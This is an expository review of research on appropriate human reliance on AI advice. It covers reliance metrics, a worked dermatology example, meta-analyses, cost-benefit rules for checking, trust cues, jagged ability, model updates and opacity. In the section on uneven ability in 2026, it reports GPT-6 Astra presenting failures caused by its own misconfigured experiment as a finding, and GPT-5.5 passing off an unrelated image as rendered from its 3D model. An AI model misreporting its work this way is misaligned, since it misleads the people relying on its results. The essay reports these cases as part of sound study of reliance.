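*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used people's behaviour to measure whether they relied on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Researchers can then compare the first answer, the advice and the final answer. The review found three views of how to make this comparison. When the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, the four possible results have the following labels under each view.

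| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
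| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

On the *traditional view*, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, whatever the person's first answer was. This is simple, but it can attribute mistakes to the AI that people would have made anyway. If a dermatologist judges a melanoma harmless and the software then classifies it as harmless too, keeping that diagnosis counts as over-reliance, although the software didn't change it.

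The *appropriateness view*, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. As *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, agreement is no clear sign that someone relied on the system. For the remaining cases it uses two fractions, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = wrong first answers that the person changed to follow right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

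RSR = right first answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Neither number means much alone. A person who always accepts the AI's advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who always ignores it has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Someone who tosses a coin at each disagreement averages 0.5 on both. The sum is 1 in all three cases, so a sum above 1 suggests that the person can to some extent tell right advice from wrong.

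RAIR can rise at the expense of RSR. Among 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, those who trusted the system more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all. In both studies, the higher RAIR seems to reflect a greater readiness to accept advice, whether right or wrong, which would look like an improvement if only RAIR were reported.

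The *dominance view*, from Cabitza and colleagues, measures whether the technology's influence on a decision was helpful or harmful. Only two of the 22 studies used it, while the traditional and appropriateness views accounted for ten each. In this view, "over-reliance" can be beneficial, because the word only means that the person gave up their own answer for the AI's.

Under all three views, the verdict on a decision depends on how it turned out. If a program correctly classifies 99% of moles of a certain kind, a dermatologist who follows it on such a mole is acting sensibly, but counts as having over-relied in the one case in a hundred where it is wrong, even if nothing about the mole could have warned them. The scores also require a known right answer, which Raees and Papangelis point out is often missing for generative AI's output. Benk and Sokol raise the same objection to calibration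 in general. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers with little at stake, since 20 of the 22 studies used lay people, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise.

### How often, and in which cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from a contradiction in earlier research. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than if they had always followed the AI, so they seem to under-rely on it. Yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which the traditional view calls over-reliance, so it is unclear from these results whether people should trust the AI more or less.

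The framework removes the contradiction by separating how often a person follows the AI from which cases they follow it in. It treats the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the AI's and the person's own first answer, and proceeds in six steps:

1. **Reliance level.** Take only the cases where the two recommendations differ, and find the share in which the person follows the AI.
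2. **Rational baseline.** Find the score for always following the AI and the score for never following it. The higher of the two is the baseline.
3. **Rational benchmark.** Find the best average score that anyone could expect by choosing case by case. This ideal chooser sees the case and both recommendations, and knows how often each is right in cases like it. The ideal chooser's reliance level is the appropriate one. A person who follows the AI more often over-relies, and a person who follows it less often under-relies.
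4. **Value of combining.** Subtract the baseline from the benchmark. The result, Δ, is the most that a person's judgement could add to the better of the two recommenders.
5. **Mis-reliant benchmark.** Find the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but in the best possible cases.
6. **Losses.** *Reliance loss* is (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ Δ, the cost of following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* is (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) ÷ Δ, the cost of following it in the wrong cases.

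The losses are in units of score because a large departure from the ideal reliance level does not always lower the score. If the AI and the person are both guessing, for example, every reliance level does equally badly. Measuring only the size of the departure would make it look like a serious problem even in this case.

### One hundred moles

Suppose a dermatologist and a program each judge whether each of 100 moles is suspicious. Both are right about 60 moles, only the program is right about 25, only the dermatologist is right about 10, and neither is right about 5, so they disagree on 35. Of these 35 moles, 24 look typical, and the program is right about 22 of them. The other 11 look unusual, and the program is right about only 3. After seeing the program's advice, the dermatologist follows it in 20 of the 25 disagreements where it is right and in 6 of the 10 where it is wrong.

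| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 20 ÷ 25 | 0.80 |
| RSR | 4 ÷ 10 | 0.40 |
| Actual score | 60 + 20 + 4 | 84 |
| Rational baseline (the program alone) | 60 + 25 | 85 |
| Rational benchmark (follow the program only on usual moles) | 60 + 22 + 8 | 90 |
| Value of combining, Δ | 90 − 85 | 5 |
| Reliance level | 26 ÷ 35 | 0.74 |
| Appropriate reliance level | 24 ÷ 35 | 0.69 |
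| Mis-reliant benchmark | 60 + 22 + (2 × 3/11) + (9 × 8/11) | 89.1 |
| Reliance loss | (90 − 89.1) ÷ 5 | 0.18 |
| Discrimination loss | (89.1 − 84) ÷ 5 | 1.02 |

The mis-reliant benchmark is the only difficult line. The dermatologist followed the program 26 times. Someone who followed it equally often but chose well would follow it on all 24 usual moles, and would have to follow it on two unusual moles, where the program is right only 3 times in 11. On the other nine unusual moles, they would keep their own answer, which is right 8 times in 11.

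The old contradiction appears in these numbers. The dermatologist scores 84 and the program alone would have scored 85, so the dermatologist seems to under-rely. But in 11 of the 16 final errors the dermatologist accepted wrong advice, 6 times after a disagreement and 5 times where both were wrong from the start. By that count the problem is over-reliance. In the framework, the dermatologist follows the program on two moles too many, which loses less than one correct answer. Following it on the wrong moles loses about five. That loss is larger than the most the pair could have gained from combining their judgments, so the discrimination loss is above 1 and the pair does worse than the program alone.

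The dermatologist's overall level of reliance is nearly right, but their judgement of individual cases is poor. It is still better than chance, since someone who followed the program in a random 26 of the 35 disagreements would expect a score of about 81.

Advising the dermatologist to trust the program less would probably do harm here. If the dermatologist rejected two more of the accepted recommendations at random, reliance would be at exactly the ideal level, but the score would fall by about one, because 20 of the 26 accepted recommendations were right. Trusting the program completely would raise the score by one, while learning to recognise the unusual moles could raise it by six.

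Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a real experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI of about the same ability. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Explanations that helped people see where the AI was likely to fail would therefore have been more useful than a general warning.

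In a study by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even someone who chose perfectly between their answers and the AI's would have gained little over using the AI alone. Participants did worse than the AI alone, but an experiment like this can hardly show the benefits of combining the two. When the possible gain, Δ, is this small, dividing by it also makes modest errors look like large losses, so the raw scores are worth reading too.

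The third reanalysis used data from Fogliato and colleagues, who had asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction at once, and others first made their own. Guo and colleagues found that deciding first brought people's reliance closer to the appropriate level, although their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Most studies of appropriate reliance have people decide first, so they may overstate how appropriate people's reliance is in workplaces where the advice appears together with the case.

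One weak point of the framework is its benchmark, which depends on what the ideal chooser could have known. In the mole example, the ideal chooser knew whether each mole looked usual. With perfect hindsight, the best score would be 95, and the dermatologist would look worse for missing things nobody could have seen. In experiments with texts or images, every case is different, so researchers cannot use repeated cases to learn how often each recommender is right. Guo and colleagues used the hindsight version in their main analysis, then confirmed their conclusions with a stricter method that groups similar cases. The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not yet cover a doctor who thinks a dose should be 10 milligrams, sees the AI suggest 20 and settles on 15.

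Discrimination loss also doesn't show what a person misjudged. The dermatologist might have failed to notice where the program is weak or misjudged their own strengths, and these two errors call for different training.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

Researchers have not calculated these losses for most experiments, but many have compared people with AI advice against the rational baseline, the better of the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 such experiments from 2020 to 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

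The average hid a large difference, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) attributes to whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed both people and the AI working alone when people were better (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when advice about it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. It also reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect, so the problem may have been fading as AI improved.

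An October 2026 update suggests that this loss hasn't faded. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a system in which AI agents search for new experiments, read them and extract the results. The update covers only generative AI, draws 1,955 results from 420 papers, and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The uncertainty range for the second figure is 0.18 to 0.52, so it's unclear whether the loss has grown since 2024.

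Only 171 of the update's results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and these may differ from the rest. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or court. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work into different sub-tasks, but this was an exploratory comparison between studies that also differed in other ways.

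People often have useful information to add to an AI's judgement, so a negative average doesn't show that they should leave decisions to the AI. The average may partly reflect experiments like the one on hotel reviews, where people had little to add. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements with a statistical formula, the result is often better than either alone. People therefore seem to lose much of the useful information in their own judgements when they have to decide for themselves how to use the AI's answer. This fits a high discrimination loss better than a wrong level of trust, although the averages can't show which is responsible.

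### When a check is worth making

All the scores so far have counted one error as one error. But the right amount of checking depends on how much an error costs. Let *p* be the chance that a piece of advice is right, *d* the chance that a check corrects the error if the advice is wrong, *L* the loss from an error, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. With one, it is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*, plus the cost *c*. The check therefore pays when

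(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the advice is right 99% of the time, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check costs $200 in staff time. A check prevents an average loss of $800 if an error costs $100,000, but only $80 if an error costs $10,000. Checking is worth the money only when an error costs more than $25,000. A person with the same trust in the system could therefore be right to check its advice in the first case and to accept it unchecked in the second, so failing to check is not in itself a sign of overtrust.

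The rule also gives the cost of misaligned trust, which arises only when misjudging the system changes what people do. Someone who believes that the system is right 99.9% of the time will think that a check saves only $80 when $100,000 is at stake. They will skip it, at an average cost of $600 per case. Someone who believes that the system is right only 90% of the time will make needless checks when $10,000 is at stake, and lose $120 per case. With $100,000 at stake, this second person's low opinion of the system costs nothing, because checking is the right choice anyway.

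The assumption that checks catch 80% of errors may be optimistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation and in 37.7% when it came with one. If checks caught only 40% of errors, the break-even point would double to $50,000.

Checks can also do damage, which the simple rule leaves out. A person who checks will sometimes overturn advice that was right. Let *f* be the chance of this and *M* the loss that results. The check then pays only when

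(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* − *p* × *f* × *M* > *c*

When advice is right 99% of the time, even a small *f* matters because nearly all the advice people check is right. If checks overturn just 1% of right advice, they create more errors than they remove, and if both kinds of error are equally harmful, checking isn't justified however high the stakes. Checking is easier to justify for the dermatologist, because wrongly overturning a "harmless" label leads only to a small operation. An imperfect check can still be well worth making when one kind of error does much more harm than the other.

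Finally, *p* should be the chance that the advice is right in the case at hand. The program judged 85 of the 100 moles correctly. It was right on 92% of those where the dermatologist agreed with it, 71% of those where they disagreed, and 27% of the unusual ones where they disagreed. A clinic with time for only a few second opinions should use them on the disagreements, starting with the unusual moles. It would still miss the five moles on which the program and the dermatologist made the same mistake, because their agreement would give no one a reason to look again.

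## How people judge a system's reliability, and how uneven ability misleads them

People have to judge a system's trustworthiness from cues, such as a published accuracy figure or a company logo. Schlicker and colleagues describe this process in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which adapts psychological theories of how people judge one another. For example, someone who meets a talkative stranger in colourful clothes may decide that the stranger is extraverted. That judgment will be right only if talkativeness and colourful clothes are signs of extraversion, and if the person notices them and interprets them correctly.

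The same conditions apply to software. The cues must be *relevant* to the system's actual trustworthiness and *available* to the person, who must then *detect* them and *utilise* them by giving each the weight it deserves.

For example, a dermatologist wants at least 90% accuracy and is about to use the system that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin. The patient has dark skin, so the system isn't accurate enough, but the dermatologist could fail to realise this at any of the four points.

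The dermatologist may judge the system by its maker's famous brand. This is a failure of relevance, because a brand's popularity is at best weak evidence of the system's accuracy on dark skin.

The software's accuracy on each skin type would be a better cue, but the maker may publish only one figure for all patients. If nine in ten test images showed light skin, that figure would be 93.5%, well above what the dermatologist wants. The dermatologist could still avoid the mistake by treating accuracy on dark skin as unknown, since in the model, people can remain uncertain about whether a system meets a requirement.

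Even if the maker publishes separate figures, they may be behind a faint link in the manual that a busy dermatologist may never open. Schlicker and colleagues list time pressure, mood and limited attention among the factors that affect whether people notice such information. People's priorities also matter. For example, someone who cares about privacy may read terms of service that others accept unread.

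Finally, utilisation fails if the dermatologist reads the 80% figure but gives it too little weight because the software was right about the last six patients with dark skin. Software with 80% accuracy will get six cases in a row right about 26% of the time, so the streak is weak evidence against the published figure. Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which a few personal experiences affected lay people's judgements more than the results of large-scale testing did. Early errors also seem to affect these judgements more than later ones.

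The model is conceptual and doesn't predict how often each failure occurs. It is useful mainly because it separates failures that need different remedies. For example, requiring the maker to publish accuracy by skin type would not help a dermatologist who never reads the figures or who discounts them.

### Certificates, brands and colleagues

Most people who use a system have never tested it themselves and rely on other people's judgements of it. Schlicker and colleagues call the results of those judgements *secondary cues*. The mole software's designers test it and write a manual. A certification body reads the manual, perhaps runs its own tests, and issues a label. Hospital managers see the label and buy the software. The dermatologist hears about it from the managers and colleagues who already use it.

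Each of these people judges the software by a different standard. The designers may have wanted to beat the best existing program on a common set of test images, while the managers may have wanted to cut costs. A dermatologist who takes the purchase as a sign of accuracy could therefore be mistaken even if the managers chose well for their purpose. A colleague whose patients mostly have light skin can honestly praise software that is wrong for a patient with dark skin.

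Information can also get lost as it passes from one party to another. The designers might give the certification body an accuracy figure but leave out the share of melanomas that the software catches. If two moles in a hundred are melanomas, a program that labelled every mole harmless would be 98% accurate but miss every cancer. People may leave out details to be brief or because they have to protect trade secrets. They may also deceive deliberately, as with the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Schlicker and colleagues cite as an example.

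Several endorsements can also mislead when they rest on the same evidence. If the certification body relied on the designers' test, the manager on the certificate and the colleague on the manager, the dermatologist who treats their endorsements as three independent opinions is counting one test result three times.

Users can also correct the designers' view of a system, as when a bug report leads the designers to judge it less reliable and repair it. This depends on users noticing the errors.

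### Why experience teaches slowly

A dermatologist who uses AI software has to judge both whether it is reliable in general and whether a particular label is wrong. When errors are rare, the dermatologist learns surprisingly little about either from daily use.

If the software is wrong 1% of the time, its errors are independent of each other, and 1,000 dermatologists each use it 50 times, about 605 of them would see no errors (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), 306 would see one, and 89 would see two or more. The three groups would see error rates of 0%, 2%, and 4% or higher, although they all used the same software.

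A long run without errors also proves less than people might expect. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below *r*, a user needs *n* faultless cases, where

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing that a system's error rate is below a small value *r* takes roughly 3 ÷ *r* cases without an error. For an error rate of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 cases, or 200 working days for a dermatologist who sees 15 moles a day. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases.

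The dermatologist mostly cares about missed melanomas, and judging how often the software misses them takes even longer. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the software would have to catch about 300 melanomas in a row. If one mole in 50 is a melanoma, that means examining about 15,000 moles.

All of this assumes that the dermatologist finds out about every error, which is unlikely. The laboratory only examines moles that the dermatologist removes. A false alarm shows up in a laboratory report soon afterwards, while a melanoma that the software labelled harmless may be discovered only after it has spread, perhaps at another clinic. A dermatologist who learns from these reports could easily conclude that the software is too cautious when in fact it misses cancers.

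Users also differ in how well they recognise a system's errors. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that this depends on how well users can do the task without help. If so, novices will learn the least from a system's mistakes, even though they have the most to gain from its advice.

Even when people can check every answer, they may think a system's accuracy is changing when it isn't. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people reviewed a system's output and gave feedback. In one, a simulated system drew boxes around objects in images. Its accuracy stayed the same, but participants in every condition thought it was getting worse. Those who corrected the boxes by hand also rated it as less accurate than did those who only marked each answer right or wrong. In the other two experiments,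 people reviewed a system that sorted texts by topic and thought it was improving, although its accuracy was also constant.

Honeycutt and colleagues connect this difference to the kind of feedback. The position of a box is either right or wrong, while the choice of which words best indicate a text's topic is partly a matter of opinion. This is plausible, but other differences between images and texts could also explain the result.

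### Abilities that do not line up

People would need much less experience with a system to judge its reliability if they could safely infer from one success that it will succeed at related tasks. This inference works fairly well for other people. Someone who can do multivariable calculus has almost certainly learned single-variable calculus first, so a teacher who has seen them solve a multivariable problem doesn't need to test them on a single-variable one. A language model's abilities don't have to depend on each other in this way.

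Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, study what people infer from a model's answers. Their *human generalization function*, written *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), is a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, given how it answered another question *x*′. These beliefs affect which questions people then give to the model, so they also affect how well it performs in use:

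human-deployed performance = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of question *x* among the questions people give the model, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The sum is over all questions. The mix of questions depends on the model, because people choose questions they expect it to get right, whereas a standard benchmark test uses the same mix for every model.

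As a result, a more capable model can give a larger share of wrong answers. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. People correctly see that the first model is limited and give it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. They conclude that the second is good at mathematics and give it all three kinds of question. If they ask equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong.

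Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any pair of models where one can answer everything the other can, as long as neither is always right or always wrong. The proof shows only that some pattern of use would cause the reversal, so they also collected data on what people infer. Survey participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. They made 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

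For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to find pairs where it would, and later used the model to predict what people would believe about questions they had not seen. It predicted that people are more likely to revise their view after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

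They then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. They repeated the comparison for users who would rely on a model only if they thought it at least 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% likely to be right. A 99% threshold suits someone for whom relying on a wrong answer is 99 times as bad as passing up a right one. A higher score means people's expectations better predicted where the model would succeed.

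| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2, largest version | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident about larger models after short interactions. For example, people who saw Llama-2 answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

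The reversal appears only at the strictest thresholds, and the differences there are small. The beliefs were also predictions of what people would think after seeing one answer, but real users see many. All eight models are long out of date, so the scores don't show how large the problem is with current models. But the formula doesn't depend on any particular model, and the mechanism could operate wherever people choose tasks for a system whose abilities they have misjudged.

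Seeing more answers may not solve the problem. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They never formed a complete picture of where different agents were strong or weak. People may also misjudge what a model will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the decisions that OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. Their average predictions were much closer to people's own choices than to the model's.

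Other evidence suggests that people don't generalise from everything they see. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 270 Reddit users saw an AI assistant that displayed either one function or three. Those who saw three thought the assistant could do more kinds of things, but the number shown had no reliable effect on the other judgements measured, including trust. A list of functions is a weaker cue than a correct answer to a hard question, so this result is compatible with the survey by Vafa and colleagues. It counts against the idea that any sign of versatility is enough to make people trust a system.

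### Average accuracy and hidden gaps

Even a person who made no unwarranted inferences would have trouble with uneven ability, because published figures are usually averages. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, analyses this with a simple economic model. "Jagged" is the usual word for AI that does very well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. Gans represents tasks as positions on a line and the system's knowledge as scattered points where it knows the right answer. Between two points it has to guess, and its expected error there is

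σ² = *a* × *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the distances to the known points on either side. The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. In the middle of a gap of length 2 it is 0.5, and in the middle of a gap of length 8 it is 2.

Gans compares the system to a bridge that alternates between safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans. An engineer would calculate an average span of 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure, even though they should refuse it. If they could see where the supports were, they could use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

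Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker's average falls to 3.4 metres, which this person can now accept without knowing where the supports are. But 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans, so someone whose work tolerates only 2 metres would still need to know which spans to avoid. In Gans's model, larger AI systems are more reliable but just as uneven, and the unevenness matters most where errors have serious consequences.

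The 5 and 6.8 metre averages differ because the engineer counts each span once, whatever its length. A benchmark that sampled tasks in the same proportions as users encounter them would land on long spans 80% of the time and give the right average. The bridge example therefore illustrates a problem with unrepresentative tests more than with averages. But even with the correct average, the walker would not know which span they were standing on. Gans argues that people learn this slowly from experience when tasks vary in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between neighbouring tasks.

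### Uneven ability in 2026

In 2026, AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. That November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the company's newest model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The score is the share of projects in which human evaluators judged the model's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The model scored about twice as high as the other models listed, but its work fell short on more than half of the projects.

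The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers three models from earlier in 2026, found that success rates did not fall as the time a human needed for the project rose. The models finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing music. The time a task takes people is a useful cue when hiring a person, but it had little relevance to an AI system's chances on these projects, so a client who relied on it might wrongly expect the failures to be the long, difficult ones.

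The look of finished work can also mislead people. One project required a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't made from the 3D model. A client would have had to open the 3D file to discover this. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge in place of human evaluators. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas the humans passed 6.25%.

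The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its own experiment. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that neither of the newest models met the employee standard.

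Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the latest models' weaknesses have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a university course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Checks found no major errors, but the first version was dull. When Mollick asked for explanations of the poems' rhythm and word choice, the model wrote confident interpretations that did not take account of what Auden had said about them. It could fix each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had not identified any of them itself.

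If this is typical, it makes the user's job harder, because someone with no special training can look up a date and find it wrong, but spotting a badly designed experiment or a shallow reading of a poem takes some expertise. A user who checks the facts and finds them all correct may also infer that the judgement behind them is sound.

Researchers know little about why AI systems' abilities are uneven, partly because it is hard to tell which intermediate steps a large model carries out. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies a network on a task where the steps are known, and where the right prediction depends on a board and its history. As the network learned to make these predictions, it formed an unevenly accurate representation of the board. This explained part of the unevenness in its predictions, but some failures remained even when the network had exact information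 about the board.

### When the system changes

A user who works with one system for long enough may still learn where it fails. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues call this understanding of a system's errors the user's *mental model* and treat it as one factor in how well a person and an AI perform together. An update to the system can make that mental model wrong. A second 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, describes a tradeoff between an update's performance and its compatibility with what users have already learned.

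Suppose 80 of every 100 moles look typical and 20 look unusual. The dermatologist has learned to accept the software's label on typical moles and ignore it on unusual ones, and working alone is right about 15 of the 20 unusual moles. The software's maker then releases an update.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Software right on typical moles | 78 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Software right on unusual moles | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
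| Software alone | 86 | 90 |
| Dermatologist using the old rule | 78 + 15 = 93 | 72 + 15 = 87 |

The updated software gets four more moles in a hundred right, but the dermatologist who uses it now makes six more mistakes than before. The maker could truthfully announce higher accuracy, which would give the dermatologist no reason to change a rule that no longer works. Measuring how many of the old version's correct answers the new version also gets right can reveal the problem in advance. Here the share is at most 80 of 86, or 93%, and all the losses are on moles the dermatologist no longer checks.

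The dermatologist would be slow to correct the rule from experience. The error rate on typical moles has risen from 2.5% to 10%, so if someone checks all of the next 20 typical moles, the dermatologist has an 88% chance of seeing at least one error. But the old version would have made at least one error in 20 such moles about 40% of the time, so a single mistake is weak evidence that anything has changed.

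Updates can also leave people trusting a system too little. Someone who stopped using a model for a task won't discover that a later version can do it. In their image experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues led some participants to believe, falsely, that the system was learning from their feedback. This belief had no significant effect on how accurate participants thought the system was, so telling people that a system is being updated may do little to change their opinion of it.

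Companies now update their general-purpose models very often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), and by November it had also released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 17.9% with Fable 5.1 to 41.3% with Fable 5.2. A freelancer who had worked out in the summer which jobs the model could do would have had to reassess it before the end of the year.

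The model that answers can even change from one question to the next. Anthropic automatically sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to its less capable Opus models, because Fable 5.2's abilities in these areas could help someone cause serious harm. A doctor who has learned how well Fable 5.2 handles statistics may therefore get an answer from a different model when they ask about a virus.

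## Opacity and whether explanations cure it

Judging an AI system by its results takes many cases, and an update can make what a user has learned out of date. A dermatologist might therefore prefer to check how the mole software concluded that a particular mole was harmless. Usually nobody can do that, because the software is opaque, meaning that a person cannot know the steps by which it reached its output. Many people see opacity as the main obstacle to trusting AI sensibly. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, quotes the US standards institute NIST, Google and a scientific journal expressing this view, and disagrees with all of them.

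### Secrecy, expertise and scale

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first arises when companies or states keep a system secret, the second when people lack the expertise to understand it, and the third from how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates.

Mole software can be opaque in all these ways at once. Its maker may hide the code from competitors. Even if the maker published it, the dermatologist would probably be unable to read it. A skilled programmer could read the code but could not tell which of the software's millions of numerical weights led it to classify this mole as harmless.

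A disclosure rule can end secrecy, but it only helps people who understand what the company discloses. Training can build expertise. Neither makes a large network easier to follow, which interpretability research aims to do. A law that forced companies to publish their models could therefore leave doctors knowing no more about why a patient received a particular result. It would still help researchers who study these models, since they need access to the weights.

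The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a more general definition in 2009. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything in it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque if no human could know all of this. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, interpret knowing the process as being able to access and check every step. Someone who understands a computer's circuits could do this for a tiny program that prints a greeting, but nobody could do it for most scientific computing. Training can therefore remove opacity only when it is not essential.

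By this standard almost all modern software is opaque, and much of that opacity is harmless. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the example of a program that displays blood test results. Its designers and users don't need to know how the computer stores each value, and good software is designed to hide such details. A doctor deciding whether to trust a system needs to know only some facts about how it works, but it is hard to tell which ones.

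In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three levels of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the general procedure a system follows, *structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that procedure, and *run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with a particular machine and input. Suppose a clinic's computer shrinks a photograph so much that the edge of a mole blurs. Someone who fully understood the procedure and the code could still miss the blurring, because it would appear only in a record of the run. A regulator deciding whether to approve the software would care more about the general procedure.

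### The argument against black boxes

The software may label a mole "harmless" because of its even border, which is a sound reason. It may instead have responded to bright lighting in the photograph and been right by luck, or it may have misread a melanoma. The label looks the same on the screen in all three cases. Unless a dermatologist knows the reason for each label, she can only apply the same general opinion of the software to all of them. That opinion may be accurate on average, but it doesn't help her decide which labels to trust more than others. If this argument is right, such poor discrimination is the main harm of opacity.

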